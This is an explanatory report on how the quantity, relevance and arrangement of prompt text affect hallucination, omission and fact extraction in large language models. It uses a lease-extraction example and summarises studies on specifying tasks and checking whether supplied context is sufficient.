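# How the amount and relevance of information in a prompt affect hallucination and fact extraction in large language models

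## The parts of a prompt and the errors to tell apart

A large language model is a program, trained on very large collections of text, that continues or answers the text it receives. People use these models to extract facts from documents, such as the rent from a lease, the faulty part from a recall notice, or the duty rate from a customs order. The text they send to the model is called the prompt. The model's answer may be correct, or it may add a fact that the document lacks, omit one that the document contains, or replace one fact with another. The result depends partly on the model and partly on how much text the prompt contains, what that text is about, and how its author has arranged it.

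### How a model produces an answer

Models process and generate text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. As a rough rule, an English token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 75 words, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The number of tokens in a text varies with the model and the language.

From the tokens in front of it, a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually from among the most probable, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text until the answer ends. In an example from Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, a model that receives "The capital of Hungary is" will probably continue with "Budapest". No document supplied the name. It comes from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it counts as learned knowledge: what a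 model can state from training, without finding it in the supplied text. (Papers usually write "parametric knowledge".)

The other source of an answer is the context, which is everything the model receives for that answer: instructions, supplied documents, earlier conversation and the question. Context length is the size of the context in tokens, and the context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Context windows* that the window also includes the answer and any reasoning the model writes before it. Anthropic's current models have windows of a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. A 15,000-word lease would fill about 2 percent of either window, so most documents now fit. But Anthropic warns on the same page that accuracy and recall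 fall as the token count grows.

This procedure does not mark where a token came from. A date copied from the lease and a date typical of leases in general are generated the same way and look alike in the output. A statement that the lease gives no date is also a string of tokens, and whether the model produces it depends on how probable it is relative to the plausible dates.

Models also do not always follow the supplied text when it contradicts what they learned in training. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 openly available models on 47,299 prompts that put a false statement, such as "London is the capital of Poland", before a question about the same fact. On average the models gave the learned answer about 30 percent of the time, and larger models tended to do so more often. Rewording the question could change a single model's rate by tens of percentage points. The models are small by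 current standards, so these rates may not hold for the strongest systems.

### What the context can contain

OpenAI's prompting guide divides a developer's message into identity, instructions, examples and context (here in the narrower sense of background material). For getting data out of documents, Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI*, list the source document, a short description of the task, a schema and, optionally, a few worked examples. Between them, and with the conversation added, a prompt about a lease could hold:

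- instructions, for example to answer only from the attached lease;
- definitions, for example whether "rent" includes the service charge;
- examples, such as another lease with its correctly filled-in record;
- source documents, here the lease itself;
- conversation history, meaning the earlier questions and answers;
- an output form, which may be a schema: a specification of the fields, types and permitted values that the output must have.

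Definitions are the easiest of these to forget. Megahed and colleagues give the example of a field for the manufacturer named in a recall notice. Unless the field's description specifies which form of the name to use, the model may return the company's full name, its abbreviation or both, and none of these is exactly wrong.

The user does not write or see all of the context. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* describes notes saved from earlier conversations, which software inserts before the user's first message, and search results that the model fetches. It also describes compaction, in which the software has the model summarise a conversation that is nearing the limit of the window, then replaces the conversation with the summary. The summary can omit details, so a rent figure that the user typed an hour ago may still be on the screen but no longer in the context.

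Source documents often come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a document store and puts the passages it finds in the prompt before the model answers. Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, built a typical system over 644 customs documents from Bangladesh. They split the documents into 6,939 pieces and converted each piece into a list of 3,072 numbers, computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system converted each question in the same way, found the 40 nearest pieces, traced them back to the clauses they came from, and placed at most ten complete clauses before the question. The model received nothing else from the collection, so if the search misses the clause with the answer, instructing the model to read carefully can't recover it.

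### The errors, in one lease

Suppose a user gives a model a short lease that runs for three years from 1 March 2026, with a rent of £1,450 a month and a deposit of £2,000. It has no break clause, which would let the tenant or landlord end the lease early. The user asks for the monthly rent and the first date on which the tenant can use a break clause.

| Outcome | What the answer would look like |
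| --- | --- |
| Correct answer and correct abstention | The rent is £1,450 a month. The lease contains no break clause. |
| Fabrication | The rent is £1,450 a month. The tenant can leave from 1 March 2027, on two months' notice. |
| Grounding error | The rent is £2,000 a month. The lease contains no break clause. |
| Omission | The lease runs for three years and contains no break clause. |

Fabrication means supplying a value that the source does not contain. A grounding error is a wrong answer given when the supplied text contains the right one; in this example, the answer gives the deposit instead of the rent. Omission means leaving out a fact that the source contains. Abstention means declining to answer or saying that the information is not there, and it is correct only when the information is missing. Answering that the lease states no rent would be a mistaken abstention, and it would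 leave the user without the rent figure, as an omission would.

These errors differ in how hard they are to catch. A user can catch the wrong rent by checking one line of the lease. Someone has to read the whole lease to confirm that the break clause was invented, and the invention will look unremarkable because many leases have such a clause. If the answer doesn't mention a break clause, the user cannot tell whether the lease lacks one or the model missed it.

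In this report, hallucination means any false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact. This includes fabrications and grounding errors but not omissions, since an omission is not a statement. Other papers define it differently. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, include logical contradictions, while *HAD* (2025) counts omission as a hallucination, along with contradiction of the input and "baseless information". *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the field has not settled on a set of categories. A published hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which errors it includes.

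Separating these errors matters because a model can be good at avoiding one and bad at avoiding another. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, generated documents from a database, so every correct answer was known in advance, and tested 35 open-weight models on them. Some questions had their answer in a single document. Others were about people or things that appeared nowhere, or about optional details that a document lacked, like the break clause. With 32,000 tokens of context, Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, answered 89.95 percent of the answerable questions correctly but fabricated answers to 53.04 percent of the unanswerable ones. The gap persists in models from 2025, where Qwen3 235B-A22B found facts more reliably than GLM 4.5 Air (96.23 percent against 91.07) but fabricated answers more than three times as often (20.24 percent against 5.75).

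Newer commercial models show a milder version of this pattern. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) tested models on 10,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, about half of them marked unanswerable from the passage. Claude Opus 4.6 abstained on 4,584 of the 5,010 unanswerable questions and answered the other 426. On the 4,990 answerable questions, it matched a reference answer 3,937 times, gave a non-matching answer 888 times and abstained 165 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched more often, 4,220 times, but also answered more of the unanswerable questions, 564.

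A separate model, acting as judge, found more than 90 percent of the 426 and 564 answers fully supported by the passage, so neither number is a reliable count of fabrications. The judge also accepted most of the non-matching answers. Either the benchmark marks many answerable questions as unanswerable or the judge was lenient, and the study does not establish which.

### Extraction and memory

Answering from memory and extracting from a document call for different behaviour. A model asked who directed a film should use its learned knowledge. If it is asked for the rent in a lease, it should give the figure the lease states, however unusual, and use learned knowledge only to read the text, for example to recognise that "pcm" means per calendar month. Megahed and colleagues describe a maintenance report that records an overheated motor without giving a cause. The correct entry for the cause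 is "unknown", even though a failed cooling system would be a sensible guess.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which six models first answered a question correctly with no supplied text. When an unrelated passage preceded the question, the models disregarded the learned answer in over 60 percent of cases. This is harmful for a question about a film, but for a question about a lease it is close to what the user wants, provided that the model then abstains instead of giving another answer.

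Supplying the source clearly helps overall. Sobhani and colleagues asked nine models the same customs questions from memory, with retrieved clauses, and with the full source documents. The best overall scorer, GPT-5.2, averaged 35, 57 and 68 percent respectively. The effect varied by task. The score for putting a series of rule changes in date order, which needs the whole history, rose from 31 percent with retrieved clauses to 66 percent with full documents. The score for judging whether a single statement about a rule was accurate fell from 84 to 80 percent, and all nine models did worse on that task with the full documents. The comparison does not isolate the effect of length, since the search could also retrieve clauses from outside those documents. Still, the results are consistent with extra text helping when the answer is scattered through it and hurting when one clause would have been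 enough.

The same is true of the lease. If the user adds a side letter that grants a break right, the model can report a date it could not have found before. If the letter also mentions last year's rent, the prompt contains two rents, and the model can easily make a grounding error that was unlikely before. A longer prompt can also reduce both kinds of accuracy at once. In Roig's tests, Qwen3 Coder 480B answered 93 percent of single-document questions correctly at 32,000 tokens and 82 percent at 200,000, while its fabrication rate rose from 12 to 28 percent.

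### Quantity, relevance and organisation

"More context" can refer to a change in the prompt's quantity (the number of tokens), relevance (how the text bears on the question) or organisation (the order of the parts and the headings or markers that divide them). Adding a document usually changes all three at once, so a before-and-after comparison seldom reveals the cause of a new error.

Neutral filler is text that has nothing to do with the question and does not resemble the answer, such as a soup recipe pasted after the lease. A distractor resembles the answer or shares its topic but does not answer the question. The deposit and the rent for the flat next door are both distractors. A conflicting statement is a distractor that gives a different value for the item asked about, such as a rent of £1,400 in an old draft of the same lease.

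An experimenter can separate the effects of quantity and relevance by holding length fixed and changing the content. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) did this with bundles of text that contained all, some or none of the evidence for an answer and had word counts within 10 percent of each other. Its "neutral" bundles came from high-ranking search results that lacked the answer, so they were probably on topic and more like distractors than filler. Comparing two studies therefore requires checking what text each label describes.

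Filler can itself change a model's answers. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question. In Pythia 2.8B, an older research model, the share of answers that followed the false sentence rose from 29 to 93 percent. That share fell as passages of true sentences about other countries' capitals got longer. In other model families, the effect of the plant-cell passage ranged from a 23-point increase to a 39-point decrease, so these results don't support a general rule about the effect of irrelevant text.

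Partly relevant text can also mislead a model. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) asked models which specific disease a drug treats and gave them passages that named only the broader disease family, such as hyperlipidemia when the answer was familial hyperlipidemia. Three small models abstained 13.8 percentage points less often with these passages than with passages that named neither the disease nor its family, and about half of the extra answers were wrong.

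The organisation of a prompt can affect the answer even when every word stays the same. OpenAI advises developers to mark where each document begins and ends, and usually to put background material near the end of the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues report that moving a statement within the same filler text can change the answer.

Preparing a prompt follows a rough order. The writer first states the task and the details that determine what counts as an answer. The writer then checks whether the context is sufficient, meaning that a definite answer can be constructed from it, and decides what the model should do where it is not. Next, the writer chooses how much text to supply, removes passages that compete with the answer for the model's attention (the mechanism that weighs tokens against one another), and arranges the rest. The output format needs a place to record that a fact is missing.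 The last step is to test the prompt on documents whose contents and gaps are already known.

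## Which task details to put in the prompt

The request "Get the rent and the key dates from this lease" is clear but underspecified, meaning that it leaves out information needed to settle the answer. A lease contains several dates, and its rent may or may not include the service charge, so the model has to guess which dates and which rent figure to give. Task details replace these guesses by specifying which question the model is answering, what counts as an answer, and what the model may infer from the text.

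### Rewriting a vague request

Suppose the user is comparing several flats. Five additions turn the vague request into a usable one.

| Addition | Text added to the prompt | What it settles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | I am comparing what each flat costs a month and how soon I could leave. | Which dates matter: the end of the lease, not the day of signature |
| Field definitions | Rent is the regular payment for the flat, without deposit or service charge. End date is the last day of the fixed term. Break date is the first day on which the tenant may leave early, if the lease allows it. | Which of several similar figures or dates is the right one |
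| Units | Give rent in pounds per calendar month and dates as day, month, year. | How to report a weekly or yearly rent |
| Rule on inference | You may convert the rent and calculate the end date from the start date and the term. Do not add anything because leases usually contain it. If the lease has no break clause, write "none stated". | What the model may work out and what it may not assume |
| Example | A two-year lease from 1 June 2025 at £300 a week, with no break clause, gives: rent £1,300; end date 31 May 2027; break date none stated. | How the definitions and rules work together |

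The purpose alone would not make the finer distinctions clear. For example, a "break date" could be the day the tenant may give notice or the day the tenant may leave, and only a definition rules out one of these meanings.

The rule on inference needs the most care. The lease described earlier runs for three years from 1 March 2026 and may not state an end date. A model told to report only what is written would leave that field blank, even though the dates given show that the term ends on 28 February 2029. If told to use common sense, the model might invent a break date, because many leases have one. So the rule has to specify which inferences are allowed and which are forbidden. The example then shows both a permitted calculation and a missing clause, with figures that differ from those in the real lease so that a copied value is easy to spot.

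### What missing details cost

Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, measured how much worse a model performs when such details are missing. They used four sets of questions that lacked necessary information. The set based on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, kept only the final question of each problem. One example is how many boys are in the third class, with no class sizes given. The researchers wanted to learn guidelines that list what a user should specify for a given type of task.

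A language model, the "prompt writer", simulated the user. It received the incomplete question, a candidate guideline and a reference answer, usually a worked solution, which stood in for what a real user would know. It wrote a new prompt, and a second model, the solver, tried to answer from that prompt alone. A third model revised the guideline based on the scores and errors, and the cycle repeated. A filter rejected prompts that copied too much of the reference answer. The resulting guideline for medical questions lists examination findings and laboratory values as details to include. One for programming lists, among other things, whether a function changes its input.

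The table gives the percentage of correct answers with GPT-4.1-mini as the solver. GEPA is an existing program that improves a prompt's instructions by trial and error, but it has no access to the missing facts.

| Question set | Incomplete question | Instructions tuned by GEPA | Rewritten without a guideline | Rewritten with a guideline | Complete question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
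| Mathematics, multiple choice | 24.8 | 42.6 | 54.6 | 89.1 | 94.1 |
| School arithmetic | 1.1 | 1.2 | 8.9 | 90.6 | 96.4 |
| Medical questions | 87.7 | 87.9 | 74.9 | 90.4 | 98.6 |
| Python programming | 33.9 | 34.1 | 49.7 | 87.6 | 77.0 |

Richter and colleagues summarise the benefit as 15.5 to 81.7 percent. These figures are the percentage-point gains on different question sets from rewriting questions with a guideline rather than without one. With Qwen3 32B as the solver, the gains ran from 10.3 to 71.4 points. The lowest figure for GPT-4.1-mini, on the medical questions, overstates the benefit because rewriting those questions without a guideline made them worse. Compared with the original medical questions, rewriting with the guideline added only 2.7 points.

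GEPA recovered so little because no instruction can supply the size of a class. On the arithmetic questions, abstentions fell from 94.6 to 15.8 percent while accuracy barely changed, so the tuned prompt had mostly turned justified abstentions into wrong answers. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose by 18 points, but guessing would account for about 14 of them, since the model had been declining 57 percent of these questions and each had four options.

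No real users took part, and a prompt writer that has the reference answer knows more than most users, so Richter and colleagues call their results an upper bound. In the programming set, the guided prompts even beat the complete descriptions, partly because the reference code has quirks that those descriptions omit, such as returning a special value for an empty string. A user asking for a function usually wouldn't know about such quirks. The arithmetic result is more convincing but less surprising, since the guideline restored deleted numbers.

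The researchers also tried a general guideline for code generation, written by human experts, on three programming benchmarks with supposedly complete descriptions. It raised the score on one benchmark from 50 to 73 percent but lowered the scores on the others, from 90 to 89 and from 77 to 71. Guidelines learned for each benchmark improved all three scores. A list of the details that matter for leases is therefore likely to help more than a general reminder to be specific.

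### Definitions and worked examples

Rathore, Ray and Kumar (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Zeolite Synthesis Event Extraction (ZSEE)*, tested detailed extraction prompts on descriptions of how chemists make zeolites, a class of industrial catalysts. Six models processed 1,530 sentences one at a time. For each step, such as adding, stirring or drying, they had to extract the word that signals it and details such as temperature and duration.

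The basic prompt is a useful example for other extraction tasks. It defined 16 kinds of step and 13 kinds of detail, and it distinguished a "sample", the thing undergoing the reaction, from a "material", something the chemist adds. It also limited the model to steps that take place in the sentence itself, which excludes the earlier heating implied by "the calcined samples".

Adding two worked examples raised the average F1 score for the signal word by about 18 points. F1 combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model returned. Much of the increase came from GPT-5-mini, whose score rose from 25 to 80. Without examples, models sometimes returned a whole clause, such as one ending "was added to 60 g water", where the annotators wanted only "added". The examples showed the models what counted as an answer.

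Examples helped less with the text of details such as temperatures and durations, where the average gain was about 2 points. Without GPT-5-mini, whose published figures for this part are inconsistent, the average gain was about 4 points.

Rathore and colleagues also report that models filled gaps from their knowledge of typical procedures, although the prompt called for explicit information only. In their example, the text said that chemists dispersed samples in a solution "and then stirred" them, and a model gave "then" as a duration. This looks more like filling an empty slot with the nearest word about time than using knowledge of chemistry. The researchers don't count such errors or link this one to a particular prompt.

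The scores are better evidence of over-extraction. With worked examples in the prompt, the models found 66 to 77 percent of the details that the annotators had marked, while 50 to 64 percent of the details that the models returned matched the annotators' choices. Misjudging where a phrase ends would lower both figures about equally, so the difference suggests that the models returned details the annotators had deliberately left out, even though one of the examples included a cooling step with no details recorded. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, and stronger models may keep to the text better.

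### Specific prompts and long prompts

Adding details makes a prompt longer, which would be a poor trade if length itself caused errors. (The number of instructions a model can follow is a separate limit.)

Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, looked for features that distinguish risky questions from safe ones. They took 369,837 questions from 13 datasets, generated six paraphrases of each, and had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answer them. They called a question safe if none of the six answers was a hallucination, borderline if one to three were, and risky if four or more were. They separately prompted a language model to label each question for features such as vagueness and nested clauses.

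The odds of a riskier rating were 2.38 times as high for questions that lacked specificity, 1.76 times as high for those with complex clauses, and a third as high for those labelled answerable. The last result is close to circular, and Watson and colleagues treat it as an association because answerable and unanswerable questions differed in too many other ways. They consider the comparison for specificity sounder. These odds are not adjusted for differences between datasets, although leaving out one dataset at a time did not change the direction of the main effects.

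Longer questions carried slightly lower risk overall, with an odds ratio of 0.81. Risk rose with length when the model had to compose a free answer, but stayed low at every length when it had to extract the answer from a passage. This gives little reason to keep questions short for extraction tasks.

In a study of mental-health advice, by contrast, replies to longer messages had a higher predicted risk of hallucinations and omissions. For *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o compose 2,075 messages from combinations of a user's background, topic, situation and tone. Llama 3.3, another 2024 model, replied to them. Annotators found hallucinations in 6.5 percent of the replies and omissions in 13.2 percent. There was no source document, so an omission meant leaving out advice that a safe reply needs, such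 as a crisis contact. The predicted risk of both was also higher when the situation in the message came from an online support forum. The researchers call the forum material "naturalistic", but GPT-4o still wrote the final messages.

To control for background, topic and tone, the researchers statistically matched messages that led to failures with messages that did not. In 76 pairs, the messages that led to hallucinations averaged 21.9 words and the others 17.1. In another comparison of 135 pairs, the messages that led to omissions averaged 21.6 words and the others 12.9.

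These pairs do not show that the extra words caused the failures, because the matching did not control for anything about the situation. The failing messages were also written at a reading level more than two school grades higher, and those that led to omissions contained more ambiguous pronouns and more medical terms. A difficult situation may take more words to describe. Ni and colleagues did not isolate the effect of length, which would require lengthening the same message without changing what it conveys.

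Their own comparison of near-identical messages in fact points to missing information. A language model judge rated ambiguity and missing clinical details as the most severe problems in the messages that led to hallucinations, at 2.77 and 2.65 on a scale from 0 to 3. The failures often involved short questions such as "How long does depression last?" Fewer than half of the hallucination cases had a close enough counterpart to be compared, so this evidence is also weak, but it fits what Watson and colleagues found about specificity.

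Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, came closer to lengthening the prompt without adding information. Six models summarised eight yeast biotechnology abstracts under seven prompts, for 336 summaries in total. Some prompts repeated one or two key sentences from the abstract after the full text, and others repeated sentences picked at random from the rest of the abstract. Summaries from the plain prompt had an average similarity score of 0.545 when compared with the abstracts. The average was 0.632 when the prompt repeated two key sentences and 0.680 when it repeated two random ones.

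The pilot's scores measure overlap with the abstract, so a summary that copies more of it scores higher. Nobody checked the summaries for false statements, so the results don't show that random repetition prevents hallucinations. A prompt that asked for a "concise abstract" scored below the plain one, perhaps only because shorter summaries share fewer words with the original. The pilot does suggest that whatever effect repetition had did not depend on choosing the relevant sentences.

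### Requests that assume something false

A wrong detail can also do harm. The question "On what date can the tenant use the break clause?" assumes that the lease has a break clause. If it doesn't, the user has given the model a false premise.

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 openly available models 270 programming requests that no one can satisfy, either because the task is impossible or because the request names something that does not exist, such as the invented software package "dotenv-vault-lite". The models also answered 91 similar requests that do have a solution. Across the impossible requests, 54 percent of the responses were hallucinations and 31 percent were refusals. Most of the rest were sound answers that, for example, corrected a misspelled name. The models wrongly refused a solvable request only once in 1,547 attempts, so excessive caution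 is not a likely result of raising the refusal rate.

Sixteen of the 17 models accepted the invented package as real. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest, supplied installation instructions, configuration options and a security tip for it. Models were much better at noticing visible faults. They went wrong on 14 percent of requests with a misspelled package name, but on 94 percent of those with a plausible, correctly spelled name that nobody had published on npm, the main JavaScript registry. Model size helped more with recognising impossible tasks than with recognising invented names. The benchmark did not include the leading commercial models, and the best model tested still hallucinated on 23 percent of the impossible requests.

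Differences between requests explained 34 percent of the variation in outcomes, and differences between models explained 15 percent. This supports checking the request before switching models. The 34 percent does not measure the effect of phrasing alone, because the requests also differed in subject and in what made them impossible.

The obvious fix for the lease is to ask whether it has a break clause, and to ask for the date only if it does. The words "if the lease allows it" in the rewritten definition serve the same purpose. Dasu and colleagues did not compare requests with and without such a condition, so this fix is an inference from their results. Checking a lease in its context should also be easier for a model than knowing every package in a registry.

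The form of a request can also carry an assumption. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) asked three models who wrote each of 9,108 scientific papers, to be answered from learned knowledge given only the title and year. The prompt required a comma-separated list of names and offered no way to abstain. For single-author papers, the models gave an average of 2.5 names, 2.3 of them wrong. The plural "authors" and the list format may have encouraged the extra names, though the study did not test a neutral version of the prompt.

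### Information compared with wording

These studies suggest that adding information to a prompt matters more than changing its wording. Richter and colleagues come closest to comparing the two directly. Their prompt writer rewrote prompts with or without a guideline, but it was instructed not to draw on the reference answer unless explicitly asked, so without a guideline it could do little but rephrase. On the arithmetic questions, the unguided rewrites raised accuracy from 1 to 9 percent, while the guided ones, which restored the missing facts, raised it to 91 percent.

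In a second comparison, from the authorship study, Zhong and colleagues retested DeepSeek-R1 on 1,004 of the papers, replacing the plain prompt with an emotional or an authoritative version. With the plain prompt, hallucinations were rarer for papers with more citations, with a correlation of −0.450. With either alternative, the correlation was −0.474, a difference that could be due to chance. This result does not establish that the average hallucination rate stayed the same, because a correlation can hold steady while every rate rises or falls.

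Adding information to the prompt made a large difference in the same study. When GPT-4o had to recall who wrote papers with at most two citations, it failed almost completely. When the prompt listed four possible author teams, it scored 79 percent at choosing the right one, after a correction for guessing. The score fell when the wrong options included real collaborators of the first author, but it stayed well above chance. Choosing from a list is easier than recall, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but no change of tone had a comparable effect.

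Other results show that wording can matter a great deal, as it did when Fouilhé and colleagues rephrased their questions. In the programming study, requests introduced as examples for "our internal docs" led to hallucinations 64 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for requests introduced as coming from someone learning the language. Each request appeared with only one introduction, so these rates come from different requests. The gap between the documentation version and the two versions phrased as questions from a person is also uncertain, with a range of 8 to 34 points. The introductions still ranked in the same order by hallucination rate after adjusting for the type of request.

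An introduction like that also gives the model evidence, misleading in this case, that the package exists, because a company that documents a package presumably uses it. Part of the apparent effect of wording may therefore come from the information it conveys.

The inference is therefore well supported when the prompt lacks a fact that the answer depends on, since no phrasing can supply that fact. It remains largely untested when the prompt already contains the facts, as when a lease is pasted in full. None of these studies varied the task details and the wording independently over the same documents. For someone extracting data from leases, it makes sense to add missing definitions and remove false premises first, then try two or three phrasings on leases whose contents are known.

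## Checking whether the supplied text contains enough to answer

A precise request still fails if the text doesn't contain the answer, as with the break date in the example lease. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) defined when a text contains enough information to answer a question, built an automatic test for this, and used it to sort the mistakes of models from that year.

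### The definition

A question has sufficient context if at least one plausible answer follows from the supplied text. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, so the answer to a question about a birthplace must be a place. The context is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, or if the question requires specialist knowledge that the text does not supply.

Text can be relevant to a question without containing enough to answer it. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) gives the example "When was the director of the film *Parasite* born?" One passage names Bong Joon-ho as the director, and another mentions an award that the film won in 2019. Both are relevant, but his birth year can't be inferred from them. Adding a passage with Bong's year of birth makes the context sufficient.

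Entailment, a common test in this field, checks whether the text supports a known answer. Text that passes is always sufficient, but sufficient text can also fail, for example because it describes another person of the same name and so supports a different answer. Someone extracting rents from unread leases has no known answer to check, so they need a test that uses only the question and the text.

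The definition deliberately allows a sufficient text to be wrong. An old draft of the lease that gives the rent as £1,400 is sufficient for a question about the rent, even if that figure is wrong. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) replaced the correct answer in a passage with a false one and put the passage among four others that lacked the answer. Setiawan told three small models to abstain if the context did not contain enough information. They answered no more than 3 percent of the questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6 percent when the altered passage was present, and 63 percent of those answers repeated the false value. Setiawan counts all of these answers as failures, although nothing in the text revealed the change. A sufficiency check can't catch a wrong document, so finding the error requires a second source.

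The label also applies to the whole request. If someone asks for the rent and the break date, a text that gives only one of them is labelled insufficient, even though the model could answer half the request. For this reason, Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, scored each part of three-part questions separately. Anyone checking a lease can do the same by treating each field as its own question.

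### Linked facts and ambiguous wording

Some answers follow only from several facts together. In an example from Joren and colleagues, the text says that Bob's mother was born in New York, which does not establish where Bob was born. It would be enough if the text added that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. A model may therefore combine facts but may not invent the connection between them. The lease's start date and three-year term are enough to work out its end date, but last year's rent and a typical annual increase are not enough to work out this year's rent.

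A question can also be ambiguous. Suppose someone asks what sport Mia plays, and the text mentions a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues call this text sufficient because it distinguishes the two people and states which sport each one plays. A careful reply would give both answers.

Sometimes the ambiguity is in the text. If the question is which country Ali lives in and the text says only "Ali lives in Paris", the context is insufficient because there is a Paris in Texas as well as in France, though many readers would assume France. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille this weekend makes the context sufficient, because nobody can take a train from Texas to France. But the reader has to know where Marseille is. The definition evidently allows readers to use learned knowledge to interpret the text, as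 with "pcm" in a lease, but it takes judgement to decide when they are interpreting the text and when they are adding facts to it.

*Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) gives a borderline case that a model judged both ways. The question was how much Metallica earned from its 2004 tour, and the article said that the band's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to the tour. The dataset labeled the article sufficient. One run of the model gave the same answer, but another judged the article insufficient because total earnings are not tour earnings. The second judgment seems reasonable, so some of the errors that studies report for automatic raters are probably disputes about the label.

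### The automatic rater

Joren and colleagues wrote a prompt for applying the definition with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model first lists the smaller questions that lead to an answer, including any about hidden assumptions or arithmetic. It then answers each one from the text, writes an explanation and gives a label of 1 or 0. For the break date, the list might include whether the lease has a break clause and whether that clause gives a date or a notice period.

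The prompt contains one worked example, whose question is when the publisher of a railway-safety booklet by Roald Dahl ceased to exist. According to the supplied text, the British Railways Board published the booklet and operated until 2001, so the label is 1.

The researchers tested the rater on 115 question-context pairs from four public datasets. People labelled the pairs without using the correct answers or any model's response. The pairs were meant to be hard, and the passages often contained a name from the question but not the fact needed to answer it. In the table, precision is the share of a method's "sufficient" labels that were right, and recall is the share of sufficient cases that the method found. FLAMe is a smaller model trained to evaluate text, and TRUE-NLI is an entailment model.

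| Method | Needs the correct answer | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one worked example | No | 93.0 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions only | No | 87.0 | 88.5 | 87.1 |
| FLAMe | No | 87.8 | 85.3 | 93.5 |
| TRUE-NLI | Yes | 82.6 | 93.8 | 72.6 |
| Searching the text for the correct answer | Yes | 80.9 | 87.0 | 75.8 |

FLAMe takes less compute to run but accepts only short texts, so the researchers split each context into pieces of 1,600 tokens and counted the whole context as sufficient if any piece was. This will tend to miss answers that depend on facts in separate pieces, such as a start date in one and the length of a term in another. The plain text search takes almost no compute and did surprisingly well, but it is useful only for test documents whose answers someone already knows.

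An accuracy of 93 percent on 115 cases means eight errors. With so few cases, the true figure could easily be from about 87 to 96 percent, and later tests have found lower accuracy. Jain and Garimella ran the same prompt on GPT-4o over 11 datasets and got accuracies from 59 to 88 percent. The model did well on two sets of factual questions where the insufficient cases had been created by removing the supporting passages. It did worst on a set of questions about Reddit posts and on one with closely matched answerable and unanswerable questions. The researchers attribute the poor results to questions that require inference. In one of their examples, a text explained what a business-rates scheme enables councils to do, but the model answered that the text did not give the scheme's purpose.

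The alternative method asks a small model five times what information is missing, picks the most representative reply, and has GPT-4o check whether the text lacks that information. This was more accurate on nine of the 11 datasets. However, on FaithEval, where the passages are on topic but lack the answer, accuracy fell from 78 to 58 percent. So the method more often accepted text that did not contain the answer, which is the worse mistake for someone extracting facts.

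Chen and colleagues tested the Joren prompt on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 model. They built pairs of cases that differed in one respect, for example by swapping a needed passage for a related one, so that only one case contained enough information to answer the question. The score is the share of pairs in which the sufficient case ranks higher, with ties counting half, so guessing scores 0.5. GPT-6 Luna averaged 0.784 over six datasets. Most of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 came from ties, where the model gave both cases the same label and so got one wrong. Ties made up 26 to 57 percent of pairs, depending on the dataset.

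This score can't be compared with the 93 percent because the measure and the cases both differ, so it doesn't show that newer models are worse raters. It does suggest that near-misses remain difficult. How a test creates its insufficient cases can matter more than which rater it uses. On one dataset, Chen and colleagues counted how many of the question's words appear in the passage. This count separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.993, but it scored 0.573 when people had written the unanswerable questions about the same passage.

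The paper's own rater, RINSE, adds up three signals: whether the text covers each part of the question, whether any passage contains something that looks like an answer, and whether a small language model's internal state resembles its state when reading sufficient text. RINSE averaged 0.837, beat GPT-6 Luna on five of the six datasets, and took 36.5 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor. Part of that lead comes from the scoring method, because a rater with a continuous score rarely produces ties. On the sixth dataset, where questions were written to resemble the passage, GPT-6 Luna did clearly better, scoring 0.799 to RINSE's 0.684.

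### How often the text falls short

Joren and colleagues used their rater on three standard datasets, with up to 6,000 tokens of context per question. The rater labelled 77.4 percent of contexts sufficient in FreshQA, whose curators had picked web pages to support each answer. It labelled about 44 percent sufficient in HotpotQA, where the context was the top five search results, and 44.6 percent in MuSiQue, whose questions require two to four linked facts.

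The MuSiQue figure is odd because the researchers used the part of the dataset whose questions are supposed to be answerable from the 20 passages supplied with each one. Some sets of passages may really not contain enough to answer the question, but when Jain and Garimella gave GPT-4o the same prompt, it judged only 65 percent of cases from this part of MuSiQue correctly. The rater probably missed some chains of facts that were in the passages, so the true share of insufficient contexts is probably below 55 percent.

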